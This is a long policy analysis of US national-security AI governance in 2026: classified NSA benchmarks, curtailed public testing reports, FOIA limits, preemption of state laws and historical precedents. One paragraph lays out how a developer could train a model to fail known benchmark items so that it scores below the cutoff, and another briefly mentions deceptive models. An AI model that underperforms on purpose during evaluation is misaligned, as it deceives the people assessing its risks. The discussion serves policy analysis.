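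Surveillance by intelligence agencies is the exception, because the security bill is arguably the right place to regulate it. The committees that write the bill already oversee the agencies and can attach conditions to their funding. A limit on how the NSA may use AI to search Americans' messages would fit in an intelligence bill, unlike a fairness standard for hiring software. Toh wants Congress to build on sections 6602 and 6603 with more detailed safeguards and independent scrutiny.

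## Classified handling and public accountability

Intelligence agencies are hard for outsiders to scrutinize because so many of their records are classified. Executive Order 14409 extends this problem to commercial products by having the NSA use a secret test to decide which AI models have advanced hacking capabilities.

### One result under Executive Order 14409

Suppose a developer submits a new model, which breaks into 74 of the benchmark's 100 simulated networks. The cutoff is 70, so the model becomes a "covered frontier model". (Both numbers are again invented.)

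At this point, only a small group of officials at the agencies responsible for the test (the Treasury, the NSA and CISA) knows both numbers, 74 and 70.

Developers may learn little from the agencies' assessments. Under the Federal Register text, the agencies share them with developers "as appropriate", which could mean a full report, a score or a simple yes. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that employees without a security clearance may not learn the results. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens, who generally can't get a clearance. A company could therefore know that its model has a dangerous skill while the engineers best able to deal with it are not allowed to read the details.

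A large developer could partly work out the classified cutoff by submitting several models. If its own hacking test closely tracks the NSA's, each answer about whether a model qualifies narrows the range, and seven well-chosen models are enough to find one number among a hundred. A small company that submits one model a year can't do this, so the secrecy favors firms that deal with the government often.

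The banks and utilities that get early access as "trusted partners" could infer that the model had qualified. Other companies defending the same software would have to wait, and they could not check why officials passed them over, because the order sets no public criteria for choosing partners.

The order doesn't require reports to Congress. A committee could still ask for a briefing, and its members could attend without a clearance, although their staff would need one. Federal law requires agencies to keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, but the administration could argue that testing a commercial product doesn't count as one. Even a full briefing is of limited use if members can't repeat what they heard. In 2011 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned that the government had a secret interpretation of a surveillance law, but they couldn't say what it was.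 The public found out two years later from documents Edward Snowden leaked.

The order lets the agencies share assessments with independent researchers as well as developers, but again only "as appropriate". It does not provide for making them public. It also creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court, so a developer that thought the test was faulty would struggle to challenge it.

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmark and thresholds are classified, but the framework that companies follow is not. The White House still didn't publish the framework. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so the companies under review knew more about the rules than the public did.

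### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, used to publish assessments of AI models. In June 2026, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to stop publishing them while agencies implemented the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. On officials' instructions, CAISI had already taken down an announcement of its work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. It continued to test models internally.

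This is the best evidence for the claim that security rules move information out of public view, because the same body was testing the same kind of product before and after the change. It has two weaknesses. First, the Congressional Research Service notes that CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about the tests, so publication already depended on officials' goodwill. Second, some officials saw the halt as part of a struggle over which agency would control testing, and winning it may have mattered more to them than secrecy.

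The center's pause in publishing research was supposed to last while agencies implemented the order, but it continued past the August deadline. In August, Congress began asking why the center wasn't publishing. A November 8 AP story in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, reported that the center, by then renamed CAISSI, had still not resumed publication. The center did help write the October guidance on AI agents, but general advice doesn't show how a particular model performed.

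Two former officials told AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

The UK's AI Security Institute could have made up for some of the lost publications. But the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, which relays a Politico report. Anthropic did not give the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only certain US organizations had access. The institute had tested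 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so its access to new models was reduced but had not ended.

### The same result under a publication law

Under the FRONTIER Act, the public-safety bill in the House, the developer of the model with 74 break-ins would instead choose the test, run it and publish the results of its risk assessment when it released the model. It could redact the parts that would help an attacker, but it would have to justify the redactions. A researcher could then compare the report with those of other companies, and a journalist could ask why a model with that score was on sale.

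A company's public score also has a weakness, because the developer might choose an easy test. The NSA has no product to sell, so its secret score may well be more accurate. The bill addresses this problem with outside assessors, but only for the largest developers.

The European Union combines some features of both. Its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models itself, or have independent experts evaluate them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, stresses that these powers have a published legal basis, whereas outsiders cannot see the criteria under the American order. Governments can therefore have access to models under public rules, even if some findings stay confidential.

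### How the law keeps records closed

Classification is the strongest legal tool for keeping information from the public. President Obama's Executive Order 13526 of 2009 lets officials classify information if its release could be expected to damage national security and it falls into a listed category, such as intelligence methods or the vulnerabilities of important systems. They may not classify information to hide mistakes, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition, but outsiders can rarely tell whether they have respected those limits.

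Classification applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so the developer in the example could still publish the results of its own hacking tests of the same model. The NSA's findings would remain secret, including any flaw that the developer's tests missed.

Hickok says that nobody could use the Freedom of Information Act to get the benchmark's criteria or results. The order can't repeal the act, however, and a person could file a request. The agency would then refuse by citing one of the act's exemptions:

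- Exemption 1 covers properly classified records, including the test and the score.
- Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects. A 1959 law lets the NSA withhold information about its activities whether or not it is classified.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information, such as a model's design.
- Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, such as drafts and advice.

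The choice of agency therefore affects secrecy even when nothing is classified. If someone requested the Commerce Department's copy of the unclassified framework, the department might have to argue that releasing it would harm a company or expose internal advice. The NSA could try to rely on the 1959 law alone. A requester who was refused could sue, and a judge could read the document in private, but judges usually defer to agencies on national security.

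Protection for business secrets is broad, too. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a 2019 case about grocery stores' sales data, the Supreme Court held that information is confidential if its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to as well. A federal statute also makes it a crime for federal employees to leak trade secrets. These rules apply to civilian regulators as well, so some secrecy would remain even if Congress moved all testing out of the security agencies.

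The law firm McDermott, in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, warns that the voluntary framework could become a standard of care, the level of caution courts expect of a reasonable company. A hospital that lost patient records in an AI-assisted attack might then sue the model's developer for skipping the government's review. To decide whether a reasonable developer would have asked for a review, the court might want to know whether the model met the threshold, but the government could invoke the state-secrets privilege and refuse to disclose that.

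### Deeks's double black box

Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, gave the accountability problem its best-known name in her book *The Double Black Box* (2025). The two black boxes are the AI model, whose reasoning even its makers can't fully follow, and the national-security state, whose decisions the public can't see. When an agency uses AI to pick a target or flag a suspect, it uses that model within a decision process already hidden from the public.

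Government secrecy and the opacity of AI models each weaken the usual remedy for the other. Outside experts can often find an opaque model's faults by testing it, but secrecy keeps them away. Congress can often oversee a secret program by questioning the officials who run it, but those officials may not understand why the model gave its answer. Deeks worries that it then becomes hard to judge whether a decision was lawful and competent, and to hold someone responsible if it wasn't.

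Her main proposal is for Congress to pass a statute creating a procedure for the riskiest national-security uses of AI, modeled on the rules for covert action. Those rules require the president to approve an operation in writing and notify the intelligence committees. Inside the agencies, she wants lawyers and technical experts involved while a system is still in development. She would also rely on less traditional checks, such as technology companies that know what they have sold and allied governments that can make their cooperation conditional.

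Deeks's argument applies only partly to the benchmark, because she is mainly concerned with AI that the government uses itself, while the benchmark covers products that companies want to sell. Customers and researchers can examine a commercial model after its release, so the inner box is less closed than in a secret targeting system. But the government's judgment about the model remains hidden, and officials could come to overestimate the accuracy of that judgment with no one to correct them. It would be easy to adapt her covert-action procedure so that the NSA Director had to tell the committees whenever a model crossed the threshold and explain the decision.

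Cleared committee members, however, may be no better than anyone else at judging a benchmark. Under her proposal, they would learn that a decision had been made and who made it, but they would need technical help to assess whether it was right.

### The case for secrecy

A detailed hacking test is close to a set of instructions. If the NSA published its 100 networks along with the methods that worked against them, criminals could try the same methods on real companies. Foreign intelligence services would also learn which attacks the American government can recognize and, by omission, which it can't. Even a score alone could show a thief which model is most worth stealing.

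Published tests are also easy to game. Suppose a model can break into 80% of networks, and its developer knows 40 of the 100 in the test. The developer could train the model to fail on those 40. It would still break into about 48 of the other 60, so a model that should have qualified would score about 48, well below the cutoff of 70. A developer could also distort the score by accident if the published test ended up in the model's training data.

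Because the system is voluntary, companies may also refuse to share information they expect the government to reveal. A developer that submits an unreleased model exposes its methods and perhaps some embarrassing weaknesses, so the order provides for nondisclosure and intellectual-property protection. The Congressional Research Service adds that storing so much sensitive material in federal systems could attract malicious actors, which is another reason to guard it closely.

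Some tests may be possible only in secret. The government knows about attacks and weaknesses that it has never made public, and it can test a model against them on classified systems. A purely public test would leave out some of the most realistic cases. IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, mentioned the government's access to classified systems when he welcomed the order.

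These arguments are strong for keeping the tasks and the successful attacks secret, but weaker for hiding everything else. Bar examiners keep their questions secret but publish the subjects and the pass mark. The NSA could similarly disclose that it tests for capabilities such as network intrusion and the discovery of unknown software flaws, without releasing any tasks. Publishing the cutoff would let developers aim just below it, but those that can query the process repeatedly may already be able to do that.

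Secrecy can also harm security. Hickok notes that cybersecurity staff at companies running critical infrastructure mostly won't know how the models score, although they have to defend against them. If a bug made ten of the simulated networks impossible to break into, outsiders might notice it within weeks in a public test, but in a secret test it might lower every model's score for years. The July breach at Hugging Face is well understood largely because OpenAI and outside investigators published reports about it.

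### Public summaries, cleared reviewers and inspectors

Several remedies would leave the dangerous details classified. The simplest is a public summary. The government could report, for example, that it tested 14 models in a year, that five qualified and that reviews took 22 days on average. None of this would help an attacker. But there are so few frontier developers that readers might guess which companies the numbers referred to, so some business objections would remain.

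Another remedy is to let cleared experts from outside the deciding agency check the test. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to give this work to federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon. These centers already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. The deciding agencies would still make the final decision. Their review would help catch technical errors, but the centers do much of their work for the Pentagon, which also contains the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The federation also proposes that NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, publish the criteria for trusted partners. Publishing them would cost little and reveal nothing about hacking.

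Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, can read classified files and publish unclassified findings. The NSA's inspector general could investigate whether the Director applies the threshold consistently, even if the order doesn't mention the office. The independence of inspectors general depends partly on the president, who can remove them, as Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025.

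Regular reports to Congress are the easiest remedy to write into law, and defense bills require many of them. Congress asked for an unclassified notice of the Pentagon's waivers on autonomous weapons, with a classified annex only where necessary. The same format would work for the benchmark.

| Remedy | Executive Order 14409 | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Not required | Developers publish model reports, audits and assessments, with redactions |
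| Outside reviewers | Not required | Annual auditors for large developers, licensed assessors for the largest |
| Inspector general | Existing powers only | Existing powers only |
| Reports to Congress | Not required | Yearly incident totals, and every order restricting a model |

The order leaves these checks out, but the president could amend it in a day to add them. Congress could also require reporting in the next defense bill without declassifying any tests.

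### The Super Intelligence Force and the White House Accord

Authority over AI also moved closer to security officials on October 4, 2026, when Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton had been intelligence director for only two months, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* By law, his office must protect intelligence sources and methods, which gives him a professional reason to prefer secrecy.

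Jay Clayton's appointment to head Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" gave an intelligence official the lead, but it didn't turn all of the Force's work over to the intelligence agencies. Clayton's earlier career was mostly in corporate law and finance, and he led the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates mainly by requiring companies to disclose information. Two of the Force's three other leaders run civilian bodies, the Federal Trade Commission and the Office of Personnel Management, according to Trump's post, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The third is the Pentagon's technology chief. The post also says that the Force will deal with consumers, public-interest groups and religious organizations.

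The Force has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities, which would make it due around February 1, 2027. Its charter also calls for a review of how the government learns about breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. That review could improve reporting of misbehaving models, but it could also send the reports to agencies that don't publish them. The charter limits recommendations on the federal response to actions allowed under existing authorities, so new legal duties on developers may be outside its scope.

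On November 5 the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will be its main contact with Clayton's group. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will focus on misuse by foreign states, international criminals and fraudsters. It also takes over the work of an AI task force announced in January, apparently the one Trump had ordered to challenge state AI laws. If so, a group with a largely security-based mission is now responsible for challenging the state laws that require developers to disclose information publicly.

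The Force followed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on September 29 with the heads of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The signers agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as AP reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

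Public accountability depends largely on who reads the audits. If the auditor reports to the board committee, as a financial auditor does, the company's own directors may be the only people who see the findings. Investors in a listed company can at least read its audited accounts, because securities law requires publication, but the accord can't require this. The audits might find serious problems and lead to good repairs, but outsiders would have to rely on the company's account of them.

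Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, but in November Gestión's *Seguridad de la IA en EE.UU. bajo la lupa* reported that the administration had still not explained how it would monitor compliance. Congress may question the companies first. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the newly elected Democrats will investigate the companies' recent conduct. A House committee can subpoena an audit even if the accord gives it no right to one.

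### The designation of Anthropic

The accord at least applied the same terms to every signer. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that officials can also put pressure on a single company without any general rule. Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed over the use of the company's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Shortly before Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026, the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk". According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, this label bars defense contractors from using the company's technology.

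Procurement law treats supply-chain risk mainly as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, the same threat model as in the defense act's provisions on theft and Chinese software. Here the Pentagon applied the designation to an American developer after a disagreement about the terms of use. A rule limiting military surveillance, or requiring suppliers to accept it, would have had to apply to everyone and survive a public debate. The designation set no such rule and showed other suppliers only the penalty they might face for refusing the Pentagon's terms.

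Deeks's hope that technology companies could act as a check looks weaker after this episode. A company can object to a use of its model only if it can withstand the consequences. RUSI argues that a firm under such a designation has little leverage to refuse "voluntary" access, and that common industry-wide standards would make the pressure easier to resist. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly warned that officials could use the role the order gives them in choosing trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

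Anthropic sued to overturn the designation, and the case was unresolved in early June. Separately, after a dispute over a flaw in the two models' safeguards, the Commerce Department imposed export controls in June that required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from the models, including its own employees. Anthropic could not easily block only foreign nationals, so it suspended the models for all customers. After a G7 meeting later that month, Trump said the company was no longer a national-security threat. The remark itself did not cancel the designation or end the lawsuit, but relations had improved enough by September 29 for Anthropic to sign the accord.

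## Whether a narrow security rule is a cost or an acceptable start

A narrow, secretive rule can still be better than no rule. Whether people who want broader rules should accept it depends largely on how it affects their chances of getting the rest of what they want.

Suppose a broad federal law would be worth 10 points and a narrow security rule would add 2, whether or not the broad law followed. The narrow rule is then worth taking as long as it lowers the chance of the broad law by less than 20 percentage points. If it also displaces state laws worth 3 points, it is worth taking only if it raises that chance by more than 10 percentage points. Nobody can measure these values, but the example shows that the two sides disagree about whether a narrow rule makes later rules less likely and how it affects existing rules.

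### The case for taking what can pass

The political argument for a narrow security rule is that some lawmakers will vote for AI rules only on security grounds. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) thinks a national-security framing may win over enough defense-minded lawmakers to make progress possible. Arnold is a political scientist who has written at length about the harms of government secrecy, so he is not an obvious ally of the intelligence agencies.

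Arnold's own plan is broad. Low-risk models would stay unregulated, and developers of intermediate ones would have to evaluate and disclose their models' risks. The most dangerous models would need audited data centers and staff with security clearances. One sign that a model belongs in this top group would be that it holds on to its goals under adversarial conditions, a misalignment concern. He called the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act a "down payment" on such a system. Congress enacted similar guidance on theft in section 6601 four months later, but a year after that it had not passed the rest of his plan.

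Arnold also argues that a government that waits for a complete law will start late on secure data centers and supply chains, which take years to build while models improve within months. He adds that disclosure rules do nothing to stop spies. Every later limit on AI also depends on secure weights, because no regulator can restrict a stolen copy, though Arnold doesn't make this claim himself.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues for contract standards because the Pentagon's security requirements give vendors a market incentive to design secure systems from the start. It also argues that Congress is "building a foundation". The group says it lobbied for section 1513, on the security of AI the Pentagon buys, and helped section 1533, on assessing the Pentagon's models, survive the final negotiations. Section 1533 covers how a model performs, so the group's approach has produced more than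 rules against theft.

Security standards probably spread through the market more easily than standards for a model's conduct. A company that sells the same weights to everyone has to guard every copy, but it could train a better-behaved version for the Pentagon and sell the ordinary one to the public. A developer loses the incentive to comply if compliance costs more than its Pentagon contracts are worth.

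Another argument for starting with a narrow security rule is that officials would gain some technical expertise by running a hacking benchmark. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, say that the government lacks such expertise and that the main task of a frontier regime, at least for now, is to reduce uncertainty about the risks. However, they want the public to learn about the risks too, and only the government learns from a classified benchmark.

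They also doubt that officials can yet define dangerous properties well enough to base a law on them, so they would regulate companies that spend a lot on AI, however their models score on tests. Their example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that beat many frontier models at coding and almost certainly fell below the usual computing threshold. A hacking benchmark might catch such a model, but it would miss one with a danger that officials haven't thought of. Their argument therefore supports building up a testing agency more than it supports testing for cyber skills alone.

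Some in industry expect a narrow start to grow, and dislike the idea. BGR Group, a lobbying firm, called the voluntary system in Executive Order 14409 "a workable starting point", while its managing director Sean Cooksey noted the general fear that it would later become mandatory. Five months later, Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduced a bill to make it mandatory, which would strengthen the system greatly but broaden it only a little.

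### The political opening and secrecy

Critics of narrow rules worry that Congress will pass one and then consider the problem solved. The record so far doesn't support this, since members introduced the FRONTIER Act and many other AI bills within a year of the fiscal 2026 defense act becoming law. But the July breach and an election kept AI in the news in 2026, and if Congress passed a security law in a quieter year, it might well turn to other issues afterward.

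The same worry can apply to fairly broad bills. When Obernolte and Trahan released their June draft, a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Critics who treat every partial measure as a wasted opportunity will probably never find a bill they can support.

The concern about secrecy has better evidence, because the Commerce Department's testing center had still not resumed publishing in November. Supporters can correctly answer that Congress could require unclassified reports in any later defense bill, but someone in Congress would first have to notice what was missing.

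### Khlaaf and West on safety thresholds

A more basic objection is that a security race lowers the standard of safety, which makes the country less secure. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) starts from safety engineering's distinction between a risk tolerance, the amount of harm a society will accept, and a risk threshold, the level above which someone has to act. Engineers can check whether a system stays below the threshold. On one common scale, a protective system at the lowest level may fail up to 10% of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level no more than 0.01%.

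Khlaaf and West argue that democratic institutions have never set such thresholds for AI. Developers have therefore set their own, and they defend loose ones by pointing to the race with China.

They cite nuclear power as historical evidence. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered similar to the everyday risks people accept. He thought that experts should estimate risks and that society, through its institutions, should decide which ones to accept. The United States developed strict nuclear standards during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so they think a race with China doesn't excuse lower standards for AI.

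Khlaaf and West also object to how AI developers use engineering terms. A safety case is traditionally an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. Developers have used the term for much vaguer claims, such as that a model will not undermine their safety measures, without giving a testable number. A Pentagon official who reads that a model has a "safety case" might wrongly assume that it meets the older standard.

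Their military examples are more concrete. The Pentagon created Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate generative AI models for defense. The task force ended with the creation of a new unit for rapid experimentation, although the Navy's chief information officer had recommended against using commercial models in operations. In Gaza, the Israeli military used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications despite evidence that such models handle Arabic poorly. The military also estimated the number of civilians in an area partly from phone signals, which misses children without phones.

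These examples show militaries adopting AI before testing it properly, but none involves a law on frontier developers. The nuclear history shows that strict limits can coexist with an arms race, so framing AI as a security issue doesn't have to lower standards. Hegseth's memo, which accepts imperfect alignment for speed, is more direct evidence that a race can lower standards. But the memo is a Pentagon policy, and no rule on weights or chips caused it.

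A clause on misalignment in a defense bill would not satisfy Khlaaf and West, who consider alignment tests and catastrophe scenarios too speculative. They blame AI safety organizations as well as companies for the weaker standards. They want public bodies to decide how much harm is acceptable in each use of AI, but concede that this can take years or decades. A supporter of narrow rules can fairly reply that someone has to protect model weights in the meantime.

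Their best answer to that reply is that weak Pentagon contract standards could spread to the whole market as easily as strong ones. Khlaaf and West point out that military safety standards often influence civilian ones, and Americans for Responsible Innovation hopes the Pentagon's will do so.

### What preemption would remove

A narrow rule is most harmful when it replaces broader ones. Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws outright. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast. Republican lawmakers were promoting similar language again that November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025), but negotiators kept it out of the defense bill.

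Some state rules have been weakened or abandoned anyway. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026 while lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department were pending. The privacy group EPIC says the new version drops important safety and testing requirements. Both states may have had other reasons, but federal pressure evidently can have some effect even without a statute.

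The July text of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the areas where the bill creates federal duties, so the public would lose some state rules and gain federal ones. Trahan's November outline would keep any state law that protects people better.

The technology industry wants a single standard. At a December 1 panel, Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, argued that conflicting state laws are especially expensive for smaller companies (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption the group assumes would follow.

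On the same panel, Fiefia said he would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. He also objected to a proposed three-year limit on state rules, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wanted Congress to identify the strongest state protections and match them.

A sponsor of a narrow federal rule could reduce the conflict by writing it to preempt only the state rules on the same subject. For example, a federal law on guarding model weights might replace state requirements on that subject but leave the states' incident-reporting rules in place. Companies would still face some differences between states, but the public would not lose a state rule without getting a federal one in its place.

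### Five questions to ask of a rule

Much of the dispute comes down to questions that anyone can check in a rule's text:

- Does it preempt broader laws?
- Does it bind private AI developers?
- Does it create or use a body whose mandate can widen?
- Does it expire?
- Does it require anyone to publish anything?

The table applies them to Executive Order 14409, the three chip bills as introduced and reported, and a hypothetical statute. That statute would require developers to put models trained with more than 10^26 operations through the NSA's classified hacking test. It would also bar states from regulating those developers' transparency, audits and incident reports.

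| Question | Executive Order 14409 | Chip package | Imaginary statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preempts broader laws? | No | No, exports are already a federal matter | Yes |
| Binds AI developers? | No, it is voluntary | No, it binds chip exporters and makers of chipmaking equipment | Yes, but only to take the test |
| Body whose mandate can widen? | Yes, the president can amend the order | Commerce could adjust the limits on chips, but not regulate models | Only if Congress amends it |
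| Expires? | No date, but any president can revoke it | Reports disagree about the main ban | No |
| Publishes anything? | No | Little, mostly notices to Congress | No |

The answers about preemption and publication matter most. The order is weak and secretive, but it doesn't remove any public-safety rules, so the main risk is that Congress will treat it as sufficient. The chip package poses even less risk by this measure, because it barely touches the subjects that a law on frontier developers would cover.

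The hypothetical statute is the only one of the three that binds AI developers, but it could easily be the worst. If a deceptive model scored below the NSA's cutoff, as in the earlier example, SB 53 might require its developer to report the deception to California, while the statute would require only the hacking test. The statute would also end California's published safety frameworks and Illinois's annual audits.

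An expiry date is harder to judge. It forces Congress to revisit a narrow rule, which gives supporters of a broader one a chance to amend it. But Congress may also let the rule lapse, and then the public loses the protection it had.

### Satellites: a security rule that took 14 years to correct

Congress's record with commercial satellites is not encouraging for supporters of narrow rules, who assume that it can improve them later. In 1998, after reports that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets, Congress used the fiscal 1999 defense act to move all satellites and related items, including fuel and ground equipment, to the list of controlled weapons (*Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522*). The act also required the Pentagon to monitor every aspect of a launch in most foreign countries, at the exporter's expense.

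The act also took away the president's power to move satellites back to the ordinary export list, even after many had become common commercial goods. Congress ordered a review in the fiscal 2010 defense act. *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), by the Departments of Defense and State, concluded that strict controls on widely available satellites hurt American manufacturers without noticeably improving security, because foreign companies sold equivalents.

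Some of the requirements made little sense even as security measures. For a launch in Russia, the American manufacturer had to guard a special table that had held the satellite, even after the satellite was on the rocket. But the law required no monitoring when American and Russian engineers discussed how to modify a Russian engine for an American rocket.

President Obama signed the repeal on January 2, 2013, as section 1261 of the fiscal 2013 defense act, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Law Clears Way for Satellites to be Removed from U.S. Munitions List*. This was more than 14 years after Congress made the rule. SpaceNews reported that the new law still effectively banned satellite exports to China, North Korea and countries considered sponsors of terrorism, but allowed case-by-case waivers.

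Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman who voted for the 1998 rule, now cites it as a reason to reject the chip package. Writing in Townhall, he recalls that foreign manufacturers built satellites without American parts and advertised the fact. He fears chip buyers will turn to Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

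His analogy has weaknesses. The satellite rule put even sales to allies under munitions controls, whereas the main chip ban targets China and four other countries. The chip bills as introduced would also let the Commerce Department change the technical limits after a delay, which addresses the rigidity that made the satellite rule hard to fix. And Huawei's growth may be due as much to Beijing's preference for Chinese chips as to American restrictions.

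The history of the satellite rule is useful for frontier AI rules mainly as evidence on whether rules that start narrow later broaden. The satellite rule covered many products, but its purpose remained keeping technology from adversaries, and when Congress eventually changed the rule, it reduced the coverage. The defense bill did at least give Congress a regular way to order the review and then repeal the rule.

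### Chemical plants: a security program that lapsed

The federal program for securing chemical plants is a closer parallel, because it put duties on private companies in order to prevent a catastrophe. Congress created it in October 2006 in section 550 of the annual appropriations act for the Department of Homeland Security, another bill that had to pass. Section 550 required the department to set security standards for high-risk plants, where an attacker might release or steal dangerous chemicals.

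Section 550 also barred the department from rejecting a plant's security plan because it lacked a particular measure. If a plant stored chlorine near a town, officials could require it to meet a general security standard, but they could not make it switch to a safer chemical, even though that would have protected the town from accidents as well as attacks.

The program had its own category of restricted information, called chemical-terrorism vulnerability information, which covered the plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. Residents generally could not read this material, and in enforcement proceedings the law treated it as if it were classified. Hiding a plant's weak points from terrorists made sense, but the secrecy also made it hard for neighbors to judge whether the plant was safe.

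The department built up a staff of inspectors and eventually oversaw roughly 3,200 plants, so the argument about skill held up. The mandate changed much less. In 2009 the House voted to let officials require safer technology at some plants, but the Senate did not pass the bill. A 2014 law gave the program a firmer legal basis but kept the limit on what measures officials could require.

Congress did correct one problem quickly. The original section did not address state laws, and the department had claimed some power to override them. In December 2007 Congress added a clause letting states set stricter rules unless these actually conflicted with the federal ones. A narrow security law can therefore set a minimum that states may exceed, much as Trahan now proposes for frontier AI.

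The program's authority was originally due to end after three years, but Congress kept extending it, and the program ran for nearly seventeen. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate. The authority lapsed on July 28, and the department could no longer enforce the standards.

The parallel with AI fails in one important way. Federal environmental and workplace regulators already had rules on chemical accidents, but AI developers face no comparable federal rules, so a rule limited to attackers leaves a larger gap for AI. The pressure to widen the rule may also be stronger for AI, because the technology changes faster and produces new kinds of incident, such as the July breach.

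Two precedents are too few to establish a general rule, but they are consistent with the short record on AI. Security measures often get stronger over time, as the limits on investment in China did. They show fewer signs of spreading to hazards that involve no adversary.

### Taking a rule in December or waiting for January

The November 2026 elections made waiting more attractive for supporters of broad rules. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They still can't pass a broad law without Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed the law, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate with every member voting, which is 31 and 11 more than those totals.

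The agenda will still change. Crowell & Moring note that Senator Mark Warner, who may become chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wants NIST to lead a process for testing and verifying AI models. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would have developers report when they lose control of autonomous agents. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, is joining the House. If Warner becomes chair, he will have influence over the intelligence bill, which often passes with the defense act, so a broader rule could reach the president in a security bill.

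It is less clear how much of this voters asked for. In one exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question combined the two. Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers. Many voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about models that deceive their developers.

The elections also made preemption more consequential. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Some of these states may pass their own frontier AI laws, which a federal statute that displaced state rules would prevent. Opponents of preemption therefore have more reason to wait until January than they would have had a year earlier. Supporters have more reason to act in December, which may be their last chance with Republican majorities in both chambers.

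A statute like the hypothetical one would therefore be a bad trade in December 2026. It would give up stronger state laws a month before a new majority takes over the House, and that majority's leading frontier AI bill is being rewritten to protect those laws.

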